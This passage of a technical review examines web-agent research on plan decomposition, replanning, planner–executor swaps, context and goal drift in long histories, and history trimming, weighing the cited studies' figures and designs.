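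These problems make the 36.4% figure imprecise, but they probably do not overturn the main result, because many of the recorded failures, such as repeated clicks and invented addresses, are clearly errors in carrying out a subgoal. The conclusion applies to small models that read pages as text, and does not show how well an agent with screenshots, or a much stronger model, would carry out the same plans.

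### Plans in PDDL and in ordinary language

Aghzal and colleagues also compared plans that the model wrote in ordinary sentences with plans it wrote as commands in the style of PDDL, the formal planning language introduced earlier. A plan in ordinary sentences for buying a winter coat had eight steps, with instructions about which menus to click. A PDDL plan consists of short commands such as `(filter_by_price "low")`.

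A language model compared each generated plan with the human one. For each human step, it recorded whether one generated step matched it perfectly, several generated steps together covered it, or part or all of it was missing. It also counted generated steps that matched no human step.

| Model and format | Perfect match | Split into several steps | Covered in full | Partly or wholly missing | Generated steps with no human match |
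|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-nano, language | 60.6% | 29.5% | 90.1% | 9.9% | 29.4% |
| gpt-5-nano, PDDL | 67.7% | 22.7% | 90.4% | 9.6% | 15.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, language | 54.9% | 30.8% | 85.7% | 14.3% | 17.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, PDDL | 66.7% | 21.2% | 87.9% | 12.1% | 10.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, language | 61.4% | 18.5% | 79.9% | 20.1% | 21.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, PDDL | 64.3% | 16.1% | 80.4% | 19.6% | 18.3% |

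PDDL plans have more perfect matches for every model, but the "covered in full" column, which is the sum of perfect matches and split steps, hardly differs between the formats. PDDL mainly makes the model write fewer, broader steps and add less that isn't in the human plan. It does little to prevent omissions, which matter most for incoherent decomposition.

The omissions can be serious. For the Audi task, both formats produced a filter for cars made before 2015, which drops the lower limit of 1992 and wrongly excludes cars from 2015. With gpt-5-nano, about 10% of human steps are partly or wholly missing. At roughly three steps per plan, up to 30% of plans could lack something the task needs.

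The PDDL plans still worked better in practice. With gpt-5-nano, they performed only slightly worse than the human plans, while the language plans did clearly worse. Runs with PDDL plans were also shorter, averaging 8.89 actions against 11.94. Aghzal and colleagues attribute the advantage to the structure that PDDL imposes through explicit preconditions and effects.

That explanation is doubtful, because the model writes the preconditions only after the plan and is told to write them so that no step comes before its preconditions hold. The plan therefore passes the classical test by design, whatever the website requires. A simpler explanation is that short commands discourage the model from guessing details of pages it has not seen. The two prompts also differ in other ways. The one for language plans asks the model whether it can break each subgoal into clicks and typing, which may encourage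 unnecessary detail.

More detail in a plan sometimes helps. When a plan split a human subgoal that the agent had been unable to complete, the agent could complete it through the smaller steps in 68% of cases with language plans and 73% with PDDL plans. Splitting a subgoal that was already compact could make it harder to carry out. The right level of detail depends on what the executing agent can do.

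### Why replanning lowers agreement but raises success

After one round of replanning, gpt-5-nano reached more subgoals and completed more tasks, but its plans resembled the human plans less. Perfect matches fell from 60.6% to 56.1% for language plans and from 67.7% to 59.0% for PDDL plans. In the language plans, the share of steps with no human counterpart rose from 29.4% to 35.0%. In the PDDL plans, the share of missing human steps rose from 2.2% to 14.5%.

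Aghzal and colleagues explain that a plan is easier to carry out if the model writes it after exploring the site. By then the agent may have learned that a menu does not work or that a link leads somewhere unexpected. A plan that avoids the broken menu can differ from the human plan and still suit the agent's situation better.

Part of the fall in agreement may come from the scoring. If the model keeps the old plan, it must list only the remaining steps. Comparing this new plan with the full human plan then makes steps from the human plan look missing when the agent has already completed them. This could explain the sharp rise for PDDL plans. The rate for language plans barely changed (4.2% before and 4.0% after), perhaps because the model more often started those plans from scratch.

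Agreement with a human plan is a poor measure of coherence. A mismatch can show that the agent forgot a constraint, such as a year limit, but sensible detours and plans that start halfway through the task also reduce agreement.

But the gain in success does not prove the new plans were better. Replanning begins only after the agent has failed at a subgoal, so it does not affect successful runs and gives failed ones another chance. A fair test would let a control group retry the old plan with the same number of extra actions. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained very little from replanning, which suggests another chance alone does not help much when the executor is weak.

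*WEBDART* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence because replanning shortened most of its agent's runs. The agent can revise its plan at any step if it finds something useful on the page, such as a filter. The researchers ran it with GPT-4o on WebChoreArena, a harder set of tasks on the WebArena sites.

| Site | Success without replanning | Success with replanning | Navigation steps without | Navigation steps with |
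|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 18.8% | 26.5% | 32.9 | 18.2 |
| Forum | 19.8% | 20.9% | 25.1 | 21.1 |
| Content management | 12.9% | 13.6% | 16.7 | 17.7 |
| GitLab | 9.4% | 11.1% | 23.3 | 21.2 |

On the shopping site, success rose by 7.7 points while the agent took almost 15 fewer steps. More browsing therefore cannot explain the gain, although the agent used extra model output to reconsider its plan at each step. The gains on the other three sites are too small to be strong evidence.

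One of their examples shows how replanning can repair a decomposition. The agent had to count one user's submissions in each forum. It planned to go through every forum, which would have taken far too long. Then it found that the user's profile linked to a list of all submissions, and it changed the plan to use that list. The original plan would have been coherent for a small site and was unworkable here only because of facts about the site that the agent did not yet know.

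### Three systems that divide tasks differently

WebDART, the agent that Yang, Hou and colleagues built, divides a complex task into navigation, information extraction and execution. For example, to find the most-reviewed audio products priced between $1,000 and $9,999, it first visits the product pages without applying the price limits. It extracts the prices and review counts into a table, then writes and runs a short Python program that applies the limits and ranks the products.

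This division could protect against context drift, because the agent does not have to track the price limits while it browses. With GPT-5, WebDART completed 31.2% of WebChoreArena tasks, compared with 22.4% for the best competing agent. With GPT-4o, it completed 15.2%, compared with 8.0%. The GPT-4o figure comes from the version without replanning, so that gain must come from other parts of the system.

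WebDART's results may come from parts of the system other than its subgoals. It also has a Python program that can filter and count reliably, and it extracts data from one page at a time, which keeps the input for that step short. The on-off comparison covers only replanning. Nobody has tested the same program and extraction method without the three-way split. The researchers bypassed the decomposition on the simpler WebArena tasks, so the 48.1% success rate there doesn't measure its value.

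*Beyond Entangled Planning* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes *Task-Decoupled Planning*, which restricts what the model sees. One component divides the task into subtasks and records which ones depend on others. For each subtask, the model receives only that subtask's history and the results of the subtasks it depends on. For example, an agent planning a trip searches for hotels without seeing the record of its flight search. If it finds no return flight, it revises only the flight subtask.

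Li and colleagues tested this on travel planning, simulated science experiments and questions about Wikipedia articles, but not on tasks that require operating ordinary websites. The results were mixed. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the method answered 73 of 100 Wikipedia questions correctly, while a simple step-by-step agent answered 72. With GPT-4o, the method answered 69 and the simple agent answered 73. On the science tasks, the method did better than the simple agent with GPT-4o and slightly worse with DeepSeek-V3.2.

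The clearest result is that Task-Decoupled Planning produced 70% to 82% fewer output tokens on the Wikipedia and science tasks than Plan-and-Act, a method that revises a global plan as it goes. It also scored higher on those tasks, so its advantage does not come from generating more text. However, output tokens do not measure how much context the model reads, and the experiment did not test the same subtasks with the full history. It therefore cannot show whether the shorter context or the division into subtasks made the difference.

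Narrowing the context may make it harder to meet requirements that span several subtasks, such as a total travel budget that covers both the flight and the hotel. On the travel tasks with DeepSeek-V3.2, the method met 32.5% of the hard constraints, more than twice the simple agent's 15%. But only one of its 120 travel plans satisfied every requirement, and with GPT-4o none did. The other methods also produced almost no plans that satisfied every requirement, so these results do not show that the restricted context caused the failures.

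Lobo and colleagues' StructuredAgent represents its plan as a tree of AND and OR nodes. The agent must complete every subgoal under an AND node, but only one of the alternatives under an OR node. In a recipe task, an AND node might require the agent to search, open a suitable recipe and note it down, while "open a suitable recipe" is itself an OR node with recipe A and recipe B as alternatives. If recipe A is unsuitable, the agent tries recipe B. If no alternative works, it repairs or removes that part of the plan. The agent therefore keeps untried branches to fall back on, which the agent with a full advance plan lacked.

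StructuredAgent completed 52.6% of 630 WebArena tasks, compared with 46.4% for AgentOccam, an agent that simplifies the page text and the set of actions. The gains came entirely from the shop and the forum, where the two agents took similar numbers of browser actions. On the map and GitLab, StructuredAgent took more actions and did slightly worse. So extra browsing does not explain the WebArena gain, but extra model calls might, since StructuredAgent calls the model to expand nodes, summarise pages and update the tree.

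StructuredAgent's results were less favourable on a set of 60 difficult Amazon tasks. Language-model judges gave it an average success rate of 35.6%, compared with 28.4% for AgentOccam, but human judges gave them 58.3% and 56.3%, a difference of about one task. StructuredAgent also took many more actions on these tasks. With the model Kimi-K2 on 281 WebArena tasks, its advantage nearly disappeared (40.1% against 39.9%).

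Lobo and colleagues switched only one component on and off, a memory table that lists possible products and the requirements each one meets. With the table, success on the difficult Amazon tasks, as scored by human judges, rose from 58.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three tasks. On easier Amazon tasks, the average success rate from the model judges fell from 83.3% to 78.3%. With the stronger Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the table brought no gain on the difficult tasks. None of these comparisons tests the tree.

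| System | What the researchers switched on and off | Better subgoals | Shorter context | More computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebDART | Replanning | Likely for replanning in the shop, untested for the three-way split | Possible during extraction | Extra model output for planning, but fewer browser steps in the shop |
| Task-Decoupled Planning | Nothing | Possible | Possible | Unlikely compared with Plan-and-Act |
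| StructuredAgent | Memory table | Possible | Possible through page summaries | Possible, especially on the Amazon tasks |

### Swapping planners and executors

If execution is the bottleneck, replacing the model that executes the plan should matter more than replacing the model that writes it. Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues (2026) tested both changes in *Does The Way You Plan Matter?*. They selected 158 WebArena tasks that an agent without an explicit plan had failed in all 25 attempts, five with each of five models. They paired three models as planners and executors in every combination. The planner saw the task and a screenshot of the first page, and wrote one plan that stayed fixed throughout the run.

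Each combination attempted every task five times with each of four plan formats: a list of subgoals, a checklist, pseudocode and a narrative. The table gives the share of tasks that a combination solved at least once, averaged over the formats.

| Planner | Executor: GPT 4.1-mini | Executor: Qwen 2.5-VL 72B | Executor: Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 4.1-mini | 4.8% | 5.7% | 9.0% | 6.5% |
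| Qwen 2.5-VL 72B | 5.4% | 3.7% | 7.3% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% | 4.3% | 7.3% | 5.5% |
| Average | 5.1% | 4.5% | 7.9% | |

Changing the executor moves the average by up to 3.3 points, while changing the planner moves it by about one. This supports the view that execution matters more than planning, at least for these models. But the differences amount to only a few tasks, and an effect of planning would have been easier to detect with planners that differed more in ability. The plan format mattered little on average, with results ranging from 5.1% for pseudocode to 6.3% for narratives.

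Planning may still have made some hard tasks possible. Across all combinations, including agents that revised their plans as they went, 45 of the 158 tasks had at least one success. Zambrano and colleagues attribute every such success to planning, but some may be luck. A task with a 2% chance of success per attempt has a 60% chance of failing 25 times in a row, and the planning agents made far more attempts. But when a combination solved a task at all, it often did so in two or more of its five attempts, which luck alone would rarely produce. New runs without a plan would help settle the question.

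### Is planning or execution the bottleneck?

Researchers disagreed about this before the current models appeared. Zambrano and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Shlomov and colleagues for the view that planning ability significantly affects web agents' success. Shahnovsky and Dror blame omitted steps for many failures, but they also write that their agents usually picked the right element and sometimes failed to perform the action on the first attempt.

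In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) provide the main recent evidence that planning is the bottleneck. They collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 variants and Claude models on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robot tasks. They lengthened tasks in a controlled way, by inserting necessary steps or combining several tasks into one, and used a language model to label the failures. As tasks grew longer, planning and memory failures became dominant.

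Researchers disagree partly because they draw the line between planning and execution errors in different places. Wang, Bai and colleagues describe a planning error by an agent that had to find the answer with the most votes. The agent left the answers sorted by "New" instead of "Top" and reported one with few votes. The same mistake would count as an execution failure in the experiment by Aghzal and colleagues if the human plan contained the subgoal "find the answer with the most votes".

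The tasks also differ in length, and a chain of combined tasks leaves much more room for a bad order or a forgotten step than a human plan with three subgoals. The two studies also support different kinds of conclusion, because supplying a plan tests whether poor planning causes failures, while a label records a reviewer's opinion about the cause. Wang, Bai and colleagues checked their labels on 40 runs and found good agreement between people and the model (a kappa of 0.84) and somewhat less between two human annotators (0.61). The labels are therefore more consistent than most, but this does not show that better plans would have prevented the failures.

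No one appears to have repeated the human-plan experiment with a stronger model, which could well change whether planning or execution is the bottleneck. Suppose that a fifth of an agent's plans are faulty and that a faulty plan always fails. If the executor completes 36% of tasks with good plans, the agent loses about 7 percentage points to bad plans and 64 to execution. If the executor completes 90% of tasks with good plans, the agent loses 18 points to the same bad plans and only 10 to execution, so planning becomes the bottleneck even though the plans are no worse.

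## Experiments that vary the length and content of the context

The small models that Aghzal and colleagues tested failed most tasks even with a human plan, and context drift may explain some of those failures. Researchers can look for drift by keeping the task the same and changing the other text the model receives. They can lengthen or shorten the history, fill it with irrelevant runs, restate the goal, or give the agent a history in which another agent has already made mistakes.

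### Long histories on live websites

Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test on websites, in *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents*. They started with 543 tasks on live sites and kept the 56 that an agent running on Claude 3.5 or 3.7 had completed. They split each task into two parts, with the second depending on the first. For example, after looking for hotels near an airport, the agent has to find restaurants near "that airport".

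Records of unrelated tasks came between the two parts, as if the user had asked for other things in the meantime. Each recorded step contained the agent's reasoning, its action, its comment on the result and the page's address. The records brought the context to between 25,000 and 150,000 tokens. The browser then showed the last page of the last unrelated task, and the agent received the second part of the original task. In the control runs, nothing came between the two parts.

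The four models completed 40% to 50% of tasks in the control runs. At 150,000 tokens, o4-mini's success rate fell from 46.2% to 21.2%, and GPT-4.1's fell from 44.4% to 2.7%. The table shows how runs ended at each length.

| Model | Success | Stuck in a loop | Ran out of steps without looping | Stopped too early | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 30.8% | 16.7% | 35.0% | 16.4% | 1.2% |
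| GPT-4.1 | 14.4% | 44.3% | 32.7% | 6.9% | 1.7% |
| Llama 4 | 27.0% | 21.2% | 40.0% | 11.6% | 0.2% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 43.2% | 19.4% | 2.7% | 0.9% |

Loops were common even though the prompt included a rule against repeating the last action and instructions for breaking out of a loop. But the mix of errors showed no clear trend with context length, so the loops are not evidence that longer contexts cause looping.

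The drop in success also has a cause other than length. In the control runs, the agent starts the second part where the first part ended. In the other runs, it starts on an unrelated website and has to work out from the history where to go. Claude 3.7 got back to the right site in 52% of these runs and completed 48% of the tasks when it did, which is about the control rate. Most of its losses therefore came from never getting back. GPT-4.1 returned in only 28% of runs and completed just a quarter of those, so it had further problems once it arrived. (The tasks on which an agent finds its way back may also be the easier ones.)

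The published averages conflict, so it is unclear how much harm the extra length did. For o4-mini, the average success rate is 33.9% in the table above but 21.7% in the analysis of returns to the right site. Length mattered a good deal if 33.9% is correct, but hardly at all if 21.7% is correct, because o4-mini would then have done about as badly on average as it did at 150,000 tokens. Including the control runs in only one average would not explain the gap.

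The experiment mainly tests whether an agent can recall a detail from an earlier session, not whether it can keep to a task during one run. One result does resemble context drift. Agents that failed to return to the right site usually carried on with the last unrelated task. In one example, an agent that should have looked for the park map of Six Flags in Mexico kept searching for restaurants on Yelp. The current request was in the input, but the history, or simply the Yelp page in the browser, could have led the agent to continue the old task instead. Starting the second part on a blank page would distinguish between these two explanations.

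Chung and colleagues also tried splitting the instruction into parts. Normally, a single call asks the model to study the page, review the history, choose an action and write it in the required format. Before each action, they added a separate call that asked only for a summary of the history relevant to the current request, which the program then added to the full history. At 150,000 tokens, Claude 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini completed somewhat more tasks with the summary, though success rates remained low. Since the summary contains only information already in the context, the gain suggests that the models had failed to use some of that information. In a few runs, the agent continued the unrelated task even though the summary was relevant.

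### Divergence from a reference model

A success rate shows that something went wrong during a run, but not whether the agent's behaviour moved away from the goal step by step. Dongre and colleagues try to measure this in conversations. At each turn, they compare the tested model with a reference model, GPT-4.1, which receives the original goal and the same conversation. If qₜ(y) is the probability that the tested model gives to a continuation y at turn t, and pₜ(y) is the reference model's probability, the difference is

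Dₜ = Σᵧ qₜ(y) ln [qₜ(y) / pₜ(y)]

This is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. It is 0 when the two models give identical probabilities, and it grows as the tested model gives more probability to words that are unlikely under the reference. Suppose the reference gives two possible next words probabilities of 90% and 10%. If the tested model gives each 50%, the divergence is about 0.51. If it gives them 10% and 90%, the divergence is about 1.76.

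They then describe how the divergence changes from one turn to the next:

Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + g(Dₜ) + ηₜ − δₜ

Here g is any systematic tendency to rise or fall, η is random variation, and δ is the effect of a reminder. The *equilibrium* is the level at which the expected change is zero. To estimate it, they fit a straight line to the observed changes:

Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + bDₜ + noise

Setting the change in divergence to zero gives an equilibrium of −a/b. If b is negative, divergence tends to fall after it has been high, which they interpret as a force that pulls the model back towards the goal.

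They applied this to the two experiments from the first section: the rewriting task, in which the pressure towards a chattier style grew, and the simulated customers. The divergence fluctuated within a band and did not keep growing. Restating the goal usually lowered it.

| Model | Condition | a | b | Equilibrium (−a/b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | No reminders | 29.202 | −1.432 | 20.4 |
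| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Reminders | 42.927 | −2.444 | 17.6 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | No reminders | 15.507 | −1.049 | 14.8 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | Reminders | 15.818 | −1.007 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | No reminders | 1.735 | −0.957 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | Reminders | 0.742 | −1.250 | 0.6 |

The clearest sign that reminders work is that the smaller LLaMA model's estimate fell from 20.4 to 17.6, but the larger model's estimate rose. These values match the scale of the rewriting task. With the simulated customers, reminders lowered the smaller model's average divergence only from 5.83 to 5.39, and lowered that of two other models by 6% and 12%.

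The estimates are also weaker evidence of an equilibrium than they appear. If the divergence varied at random around a fixed average, with no memory of earlier turns, a high value would usually be followed by a lower one, and the fitted slope b would be about −1. Four of the six slopes are within 0.25 of that value, so they do not show that anything pulls the model back toward an equilibrium. The slope of −2.444 is a problem for the theory, because it implies that each deviation from the equilibrium is multiplied by 1 + b, or −1.444, at the next turn. Deviations would then grow by 44% per turn and switch sign each time, so the model would never settle at 17.6.

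Each line also seems to be based on only seven changes, since the task has eight turns. When GPT-4.1 is compared with itself, the estimated equilibrium is 1.8, but it should be close to 0. That error is not much smaller than the 2.8-point effect of the reminders.

Scores from a language-model judge are better evidence that reminders help. The judge rated how well the simulated customers' replies fitted their profile, goal and conversation on a five-point scale. Reminders raised the average score from 2.84 to 3.30 for LLaMA-3.1-8B, and by more for the other two models.

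### Would the result hold on websites?

The simulated customers' divergence from GPT-4.1 was roughly as high in early turns as in late ones. But two models can diverge just by wording the same request differently, so the steady divergence may mean that the tested model's style differed from GPT-4.1's throughout and that neither model drifted. The measure Δ from the section on sequential decisions avoids this problem by giving the same model two different tasks with the same history, so that differences in style cancel out.

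The dialogues were also short, and the model that might drift was playing the user. A web agent reads whole pages between actions, often thousands of tokens at a time, and chooses from a limited set of clicks and commands. A reminder might help the agent if the goal is far back in a long history, but it should help much less if the agent's program already repeats the goal before every action.

Even if drift on websites leveled off, it could still ruin many long runs, because with a constant error rate per step, the chance of at least one error grows with the number of steps. A customer who says something slightly off in one turn can correct it in the next, but an agent that has paid for the wrong jacket may not be able to undo the purchase.

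### Goal drift over 100,000 tokens

Arike and colleagues tested much longer histories in their trading simulation, where they could measure the agent's behaviour directly from its trades. Their main score measures how far the share of the budget invested in line with the agent's goal falls between an undisturbed run and a test run. If the share is 80% in the undisturbed run and 60% in the test run, the drift score is 0.2.

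In one setting, the agent received messages that favoured the competing goal, though none ordered it to change course. When the prompt simply stated the agent's goal, the four models had drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93 if the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 if it was low emissions. A stronger prompt, which told the agent that the stated goal was its "one and only goal", reduced drift for every model. Drift therefore depended heavily on how the goal was worded, even though the goal stayed in the context throughout.

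In another setting, the agent had to pursue profit temporarily before returning to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds on the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 rounds and more than 90,000 tokens, and only occasionally failed to sell those left from the temporary phase. All four models drifted more after a longer temporary phase.

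The longer phase puts more text between the goal and the agent's decision, but it also adds more examples of the agent pursuing profit. To separate these effects, the researchers replaced the whole phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. Nearly all models drifted much less with this filler, so distance from the goal could not explain most of the drift. In a further test, the researchers kept the messages to the agent but replaced its replies with random strings. Drift rose with the number of random replies.

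They conclude that agents imitate patterns in their history, but call the evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations are not statistically significant. The drift score is also a problem, because an agent that imitates random strings cannot place orders at all and gets the highest possible score. The test may therefore show only that agents copy the form of earlier replies, not that they adopt the goal behind earlier actions.

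*Vending-Bench*, which tests agents on running a simulated vending-machine business, also provides evidence against a simple effect of context length. *The Horizon Gap* reports that every model had some runs that collapsed into a loop, and that these collapses had no clear relation to how full the context was.

### Taking over another agent's drift

Menon and colleagues repeated the trading simulation with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They scored the agent's position at each round instead of its purchases over the whole run:

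drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (aligned investments − misaligned investments) / total budget

An agent with 70% of its budget in suitable stocks and 30% in unsuitable ones scores 0.3. Over 30 rounds of messages that pushed against the profit goal, every model except GPT-4o-mini stayed at or near zero.

Next, the newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini, which had drifted over 30 rounds, and continued for 10 more with instructions that still set the profit goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly made the drift worse. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but did not fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered reliably. In a longer version with a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift.

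A model that takes over from an earlier agent inherits its portfolio as well as its messages. It therefore starts with a high drift score and has to sell stocks to lower it, even if the history has no effect on its judgement. This can't explain why Qwen and Gemini moved further from the goal, but it may explain some of the smaller scores. A better design would test a clean history with a bad portfolio and a bad history with a clean portfolio. On a shopping site, the equivalent would be to vary the log and the basket's contents separately.

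Unclear instructions also caused part of the effect. GPT-5-mini recovered reliably only when the prompt stated that the whole budget, including stocks it already held, had to serve the goal.

Another test is close to the comparison that defines Δ, because the researchers kept the history and changed the task. After a model had pursued profit for 15 rounds, they rewrote its instructions to make low emissions the goal and let it continue. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal, as did the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently carried on as before, even though the new goal was in their context.

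Inherited drift was much weaker in a second simulation, in which the agent had to order a queue of emergency patients by whether they had insurance. Under pressure from the messages, only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift after taking over. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue leaves less room for confusion than managing a portfolio. They took each inherited history in the trading test from a single run of GPT-4o-mini, so another bad run might have had a different effect.

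Neither of these studies involved websites, and both used persistent messages that argued against the goal. Ordinary web pages contain distractions, such as the recommendation for a better-rated jacket, but seldom a series of emails asking the agent to spend more. The trading results show that a history can outweigh a goal that is still in the context, but not how often this happens to web agents.

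### Trimming and summarising the history

If old text can mislead an agent, removing it should help. Lodha, Pahlavikhah Varnosfaderani and colleagues (2026), in *Less Context, Better Agents*, tested this with a GPT-5 agent that fills in expense forms in Microsoft's business software. The agent uses commands to open forms, set fields and press buttons instead of operating a browser, but its work is similar to a web agent's. It has to enter each item of a hotel bill until the amount left over is exactly zero. The agent attempted each of 50 bills five times.

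The researchers compared the full history with a history of only the last five commands and their results, and with a version that added a short summary of earlier steps.

| | Full history | Last five commands | Last five and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills completed | 71.0% | 79.0% | 91.6% |
| Tokens used, in thousands | 1,481 | 535 | 553 |
| Failures from outdated form data | 34 | 6 | 4 |
| Failures from stopping too early | 9 | 18 | 3 |
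| Failures from repeated or skipped items | 12 | 11 | 5 |
| Other failures | 18 | 18 | 9 |

The task, including the list of items, stayed in the context in all three versions, so losing the goal can't explain the differences between them. With the full history, the agent often acted on old copies of a form. With only five commands, it made far fewer of those mistakes but stopped too early twice as often, presumably because it could no longer see how much it had done. The summary prevented most of the early stops without making the agent act on old copies again.

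The reason the summary worked so well is not entirely clear. It covered only the three interactions just before the cut, so on a long bill it could not list every item the agent had entered. The gain was also much smaller with Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 92.0% to 94.5%.

History from completed tasks can also hurt performance. In *Think or Remember* (2026), a small model, Qwen3-8B, worked through series of simulated science tasks. It solved 30 of 96 new tasks when each began with an empty history, but only 17 when it kept the history of the previous ones. These tasks were separate, unlike the second parts in the web experiment by Chung and colleagues, so a failure to recall an earlier detail is less likely to explain the drop.

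The 2026 evidence for web agents is less specific because the systems combine several remedies. *Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) describes a trained program that edits the context of a web-search agent. The program records requirements and earlier attempts and removes unhelpful search results. This reduced loops, but the result does not show which change mattered. The summariser in *ColorBrowserAgent* keeps details only for the current subgoal and also corrects the agent when its planned action conflicts with stored expert advice.

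*EgoUseBench* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compared full, thinned-out and summarised histories for agents that use copies of Amazon, YouTube and Google Maps. The agents shopped or saved places, and their history was video from the user's point of view, as smart glasses would record it. Longer histories did not consistently help, but alerts that the scene had changed improved success. Agents also had more trouble when new video invalidated a choice they had already made than when it first showed them what to choose. This resembles the trading agents' difficulty with selling old stocks.

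None of these experiments tests the effect of adding a plain restatement of a web agent's goal while keeping everything else the same, so it is still unknown whether reminders reduce drift on websites.

### Four mechanisms and how to tell them apart

These results point to at least four ways in which an agent can stop acting on its task, each with a different remedy:

- *The goal is missing.* The program cuts it from the context or a summary leaves it out. *The Horizon Gap* cites a result called "Governance Decay", in which compressing the context silently removes information.
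- *The goal is outweighed.* It is in the context, but other material has more influence on the next action.
- *The agent imitates its earlier errors.* This is one form of the self-conditioning described earlier.
- *The record of progress is missing.* The agent still follows the goal but does not know what it has already done.

*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes "commitment drift", where the goal is absent from later contexts, from "binding drift", where the goal and the things it refers to are both present but the model loses the link between them. For example, an agent might still have "size M" in its context but wrongly apply it to a pair of trousers.

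To tell the mechanisms apart, a researcher can stop a run just before it goes wrong, change one part of the model's input, and continue from there several times. *When to Forget* (2026) applies the same idea to memory by considering how removing or compressing a record at a given moment would change later success. The effect depends on timing, since the record of a failed search is useful while the agent might repeat that search and may be useless afterwards.

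In the jacket example, suppose the agent is about to buy the jacket for 95 euros.

The researcher first checks whether the goal is missing from the exact text of the model's input. If the sentence stating the 80-euro limit is not there, they restore only that sentence. If the agent then rejects the jacket, the missing text caused the error. If the limit was already there, a missing goal did not cause the error.

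**Outweighed goal.** The researcher keeps the task's limit in the input and replaces old product pages with neutral text of the same length. If the agent now keeps to the limit, the content of those pages was the problem. If it keeps to the limit only when the pages are removed without a replacement, the problem was their length. In both versions, the agent's own earlier actions have to stay in the history, because removing them would also remove any errors it might imitate.

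**Imitated errors.** The researcher prepares two histories of equal length that end on the same page with the same basket. In both, the agent has added two jackets to the basket and later removed them. The jackets cost more than 80 euros in the first history and less in the second. If the agent breaks the 80-euro limit more often after the first history, its earlier errors are influencing it. Keeping the basket the same avoids the problem with the inherited portfolios.

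An agent without a reliable record of its progress could put a second jacket in the basket, though this would not explain the 95-euro jacket. To test for this, the researcher adds an accurate list of completed steps in one run without restating the goal, and restates the goal without the list in another. If only the list prevents the second jacket, the error came from missing information about completed steps, not about the goal.

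The table shows which change should help under each mechanism if it acts alone.

| Change to the input | Goal missing | Goal outweighed | Errors imitated | Progress missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restate the goal just before the next action | Helps | Helps | Little effect | Little effect |
| Replace old pages with neutral text | No effect | Helps if their content was the problem | No effect | No effect |
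| Replace the agent's earlier errors with correct actions | No effect | Little effect | Helps | No effect |
| Add a list of completed steps | No effect | Little effect | Little effect | Helps |

A reminder of the goal is a poor test on its own, because it should help whether the goal was missing from the context or outweighed by the rest of it. A long history may also both outweigh the goal and contain errors that the agent imitates. Addressing only one of these problems would then help only partly, and the researcher would have to address both.

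Good evidence from outside the web already shows that a missing record of progress can cause failure. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks that required a set number of valid items. On one kind of task, agents succeeded 25% to 50% of the time with a program that tracked the remaining work. They never succeeded with standard programs or with programs that only checked whether the work was complete before letting the agent stop.

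### What an agent without a history can lose

The four mechanisms also help explain the failures of the agents that Shahnovsky and Dror tested. Their program repeats the objective at every step and keeps only the previous action, so the goal cannot have dropped out of the context, and no long history could outweigh it. The agents could imitate at most one earlier error at a time.

Nothing in the model's input accumulates over such a run, so any decline in performance must come from the pages the agent reaches. A long or distracting page can still influence the model more than the goal does at any step, but taking more steps does not by itself make this more likely.

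The missing record of progress, by contrast, matters more as the run goes on, because the agent has taken more actions that it cannot see. This fits the repeated actions and incomplete answers in their results, although malformed commands also caused some of the repetition. Repeating the plan at every step does not solve the problem, because the plan does not show which steps the agent has completed. A simple experiment would have the program mark each completed step in the plan and leave everything else unchanged. If the agent then repeated fewer steps and finished more tasks, the missing record caused what looked like context drift.

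## Comparing stated plans with actions

Many agents never write down their subgoals, so reviewers of failed runs often have to guess them. A *declared plan*, which the agent writes out before or during a run, can help locate the fault, but only if the agent carries it out and it reflects what actually produces the agent's actions. A plan for the jacket with no step for the size would then indicate faulty decomposition. If the plan included the 80-euro limit and the agent paid 95 euros, that would indicate that the fault arose later.

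### Three ways to run the same task

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, compared three conditions:

- **No plan.** A generic step-by-step program asks the model for one action at a time.
- **Plan in the prompt.** The model chooses a planning mode and writes a plan. The same generic program then adds the plan to the model's input, but nothing forces the agent to follow it.
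- **Routed plan.** The model chooses a planning mode, and a fixed rule passes the task to a program built for that mode.

| Planning mode | How the matching program works |
|---|---|
| Predefined | Writes all steps in advance and never changes them |
| Sequential | Carries out one step, looks at the result and revises the remaining steps if necessary |
| Hierarchical | Divides the task into subgoals, divides those further and hands the parts to separate workers |
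| Search | Writes up to four competing plans, runs each from a fresh start and has a model pick the best run |

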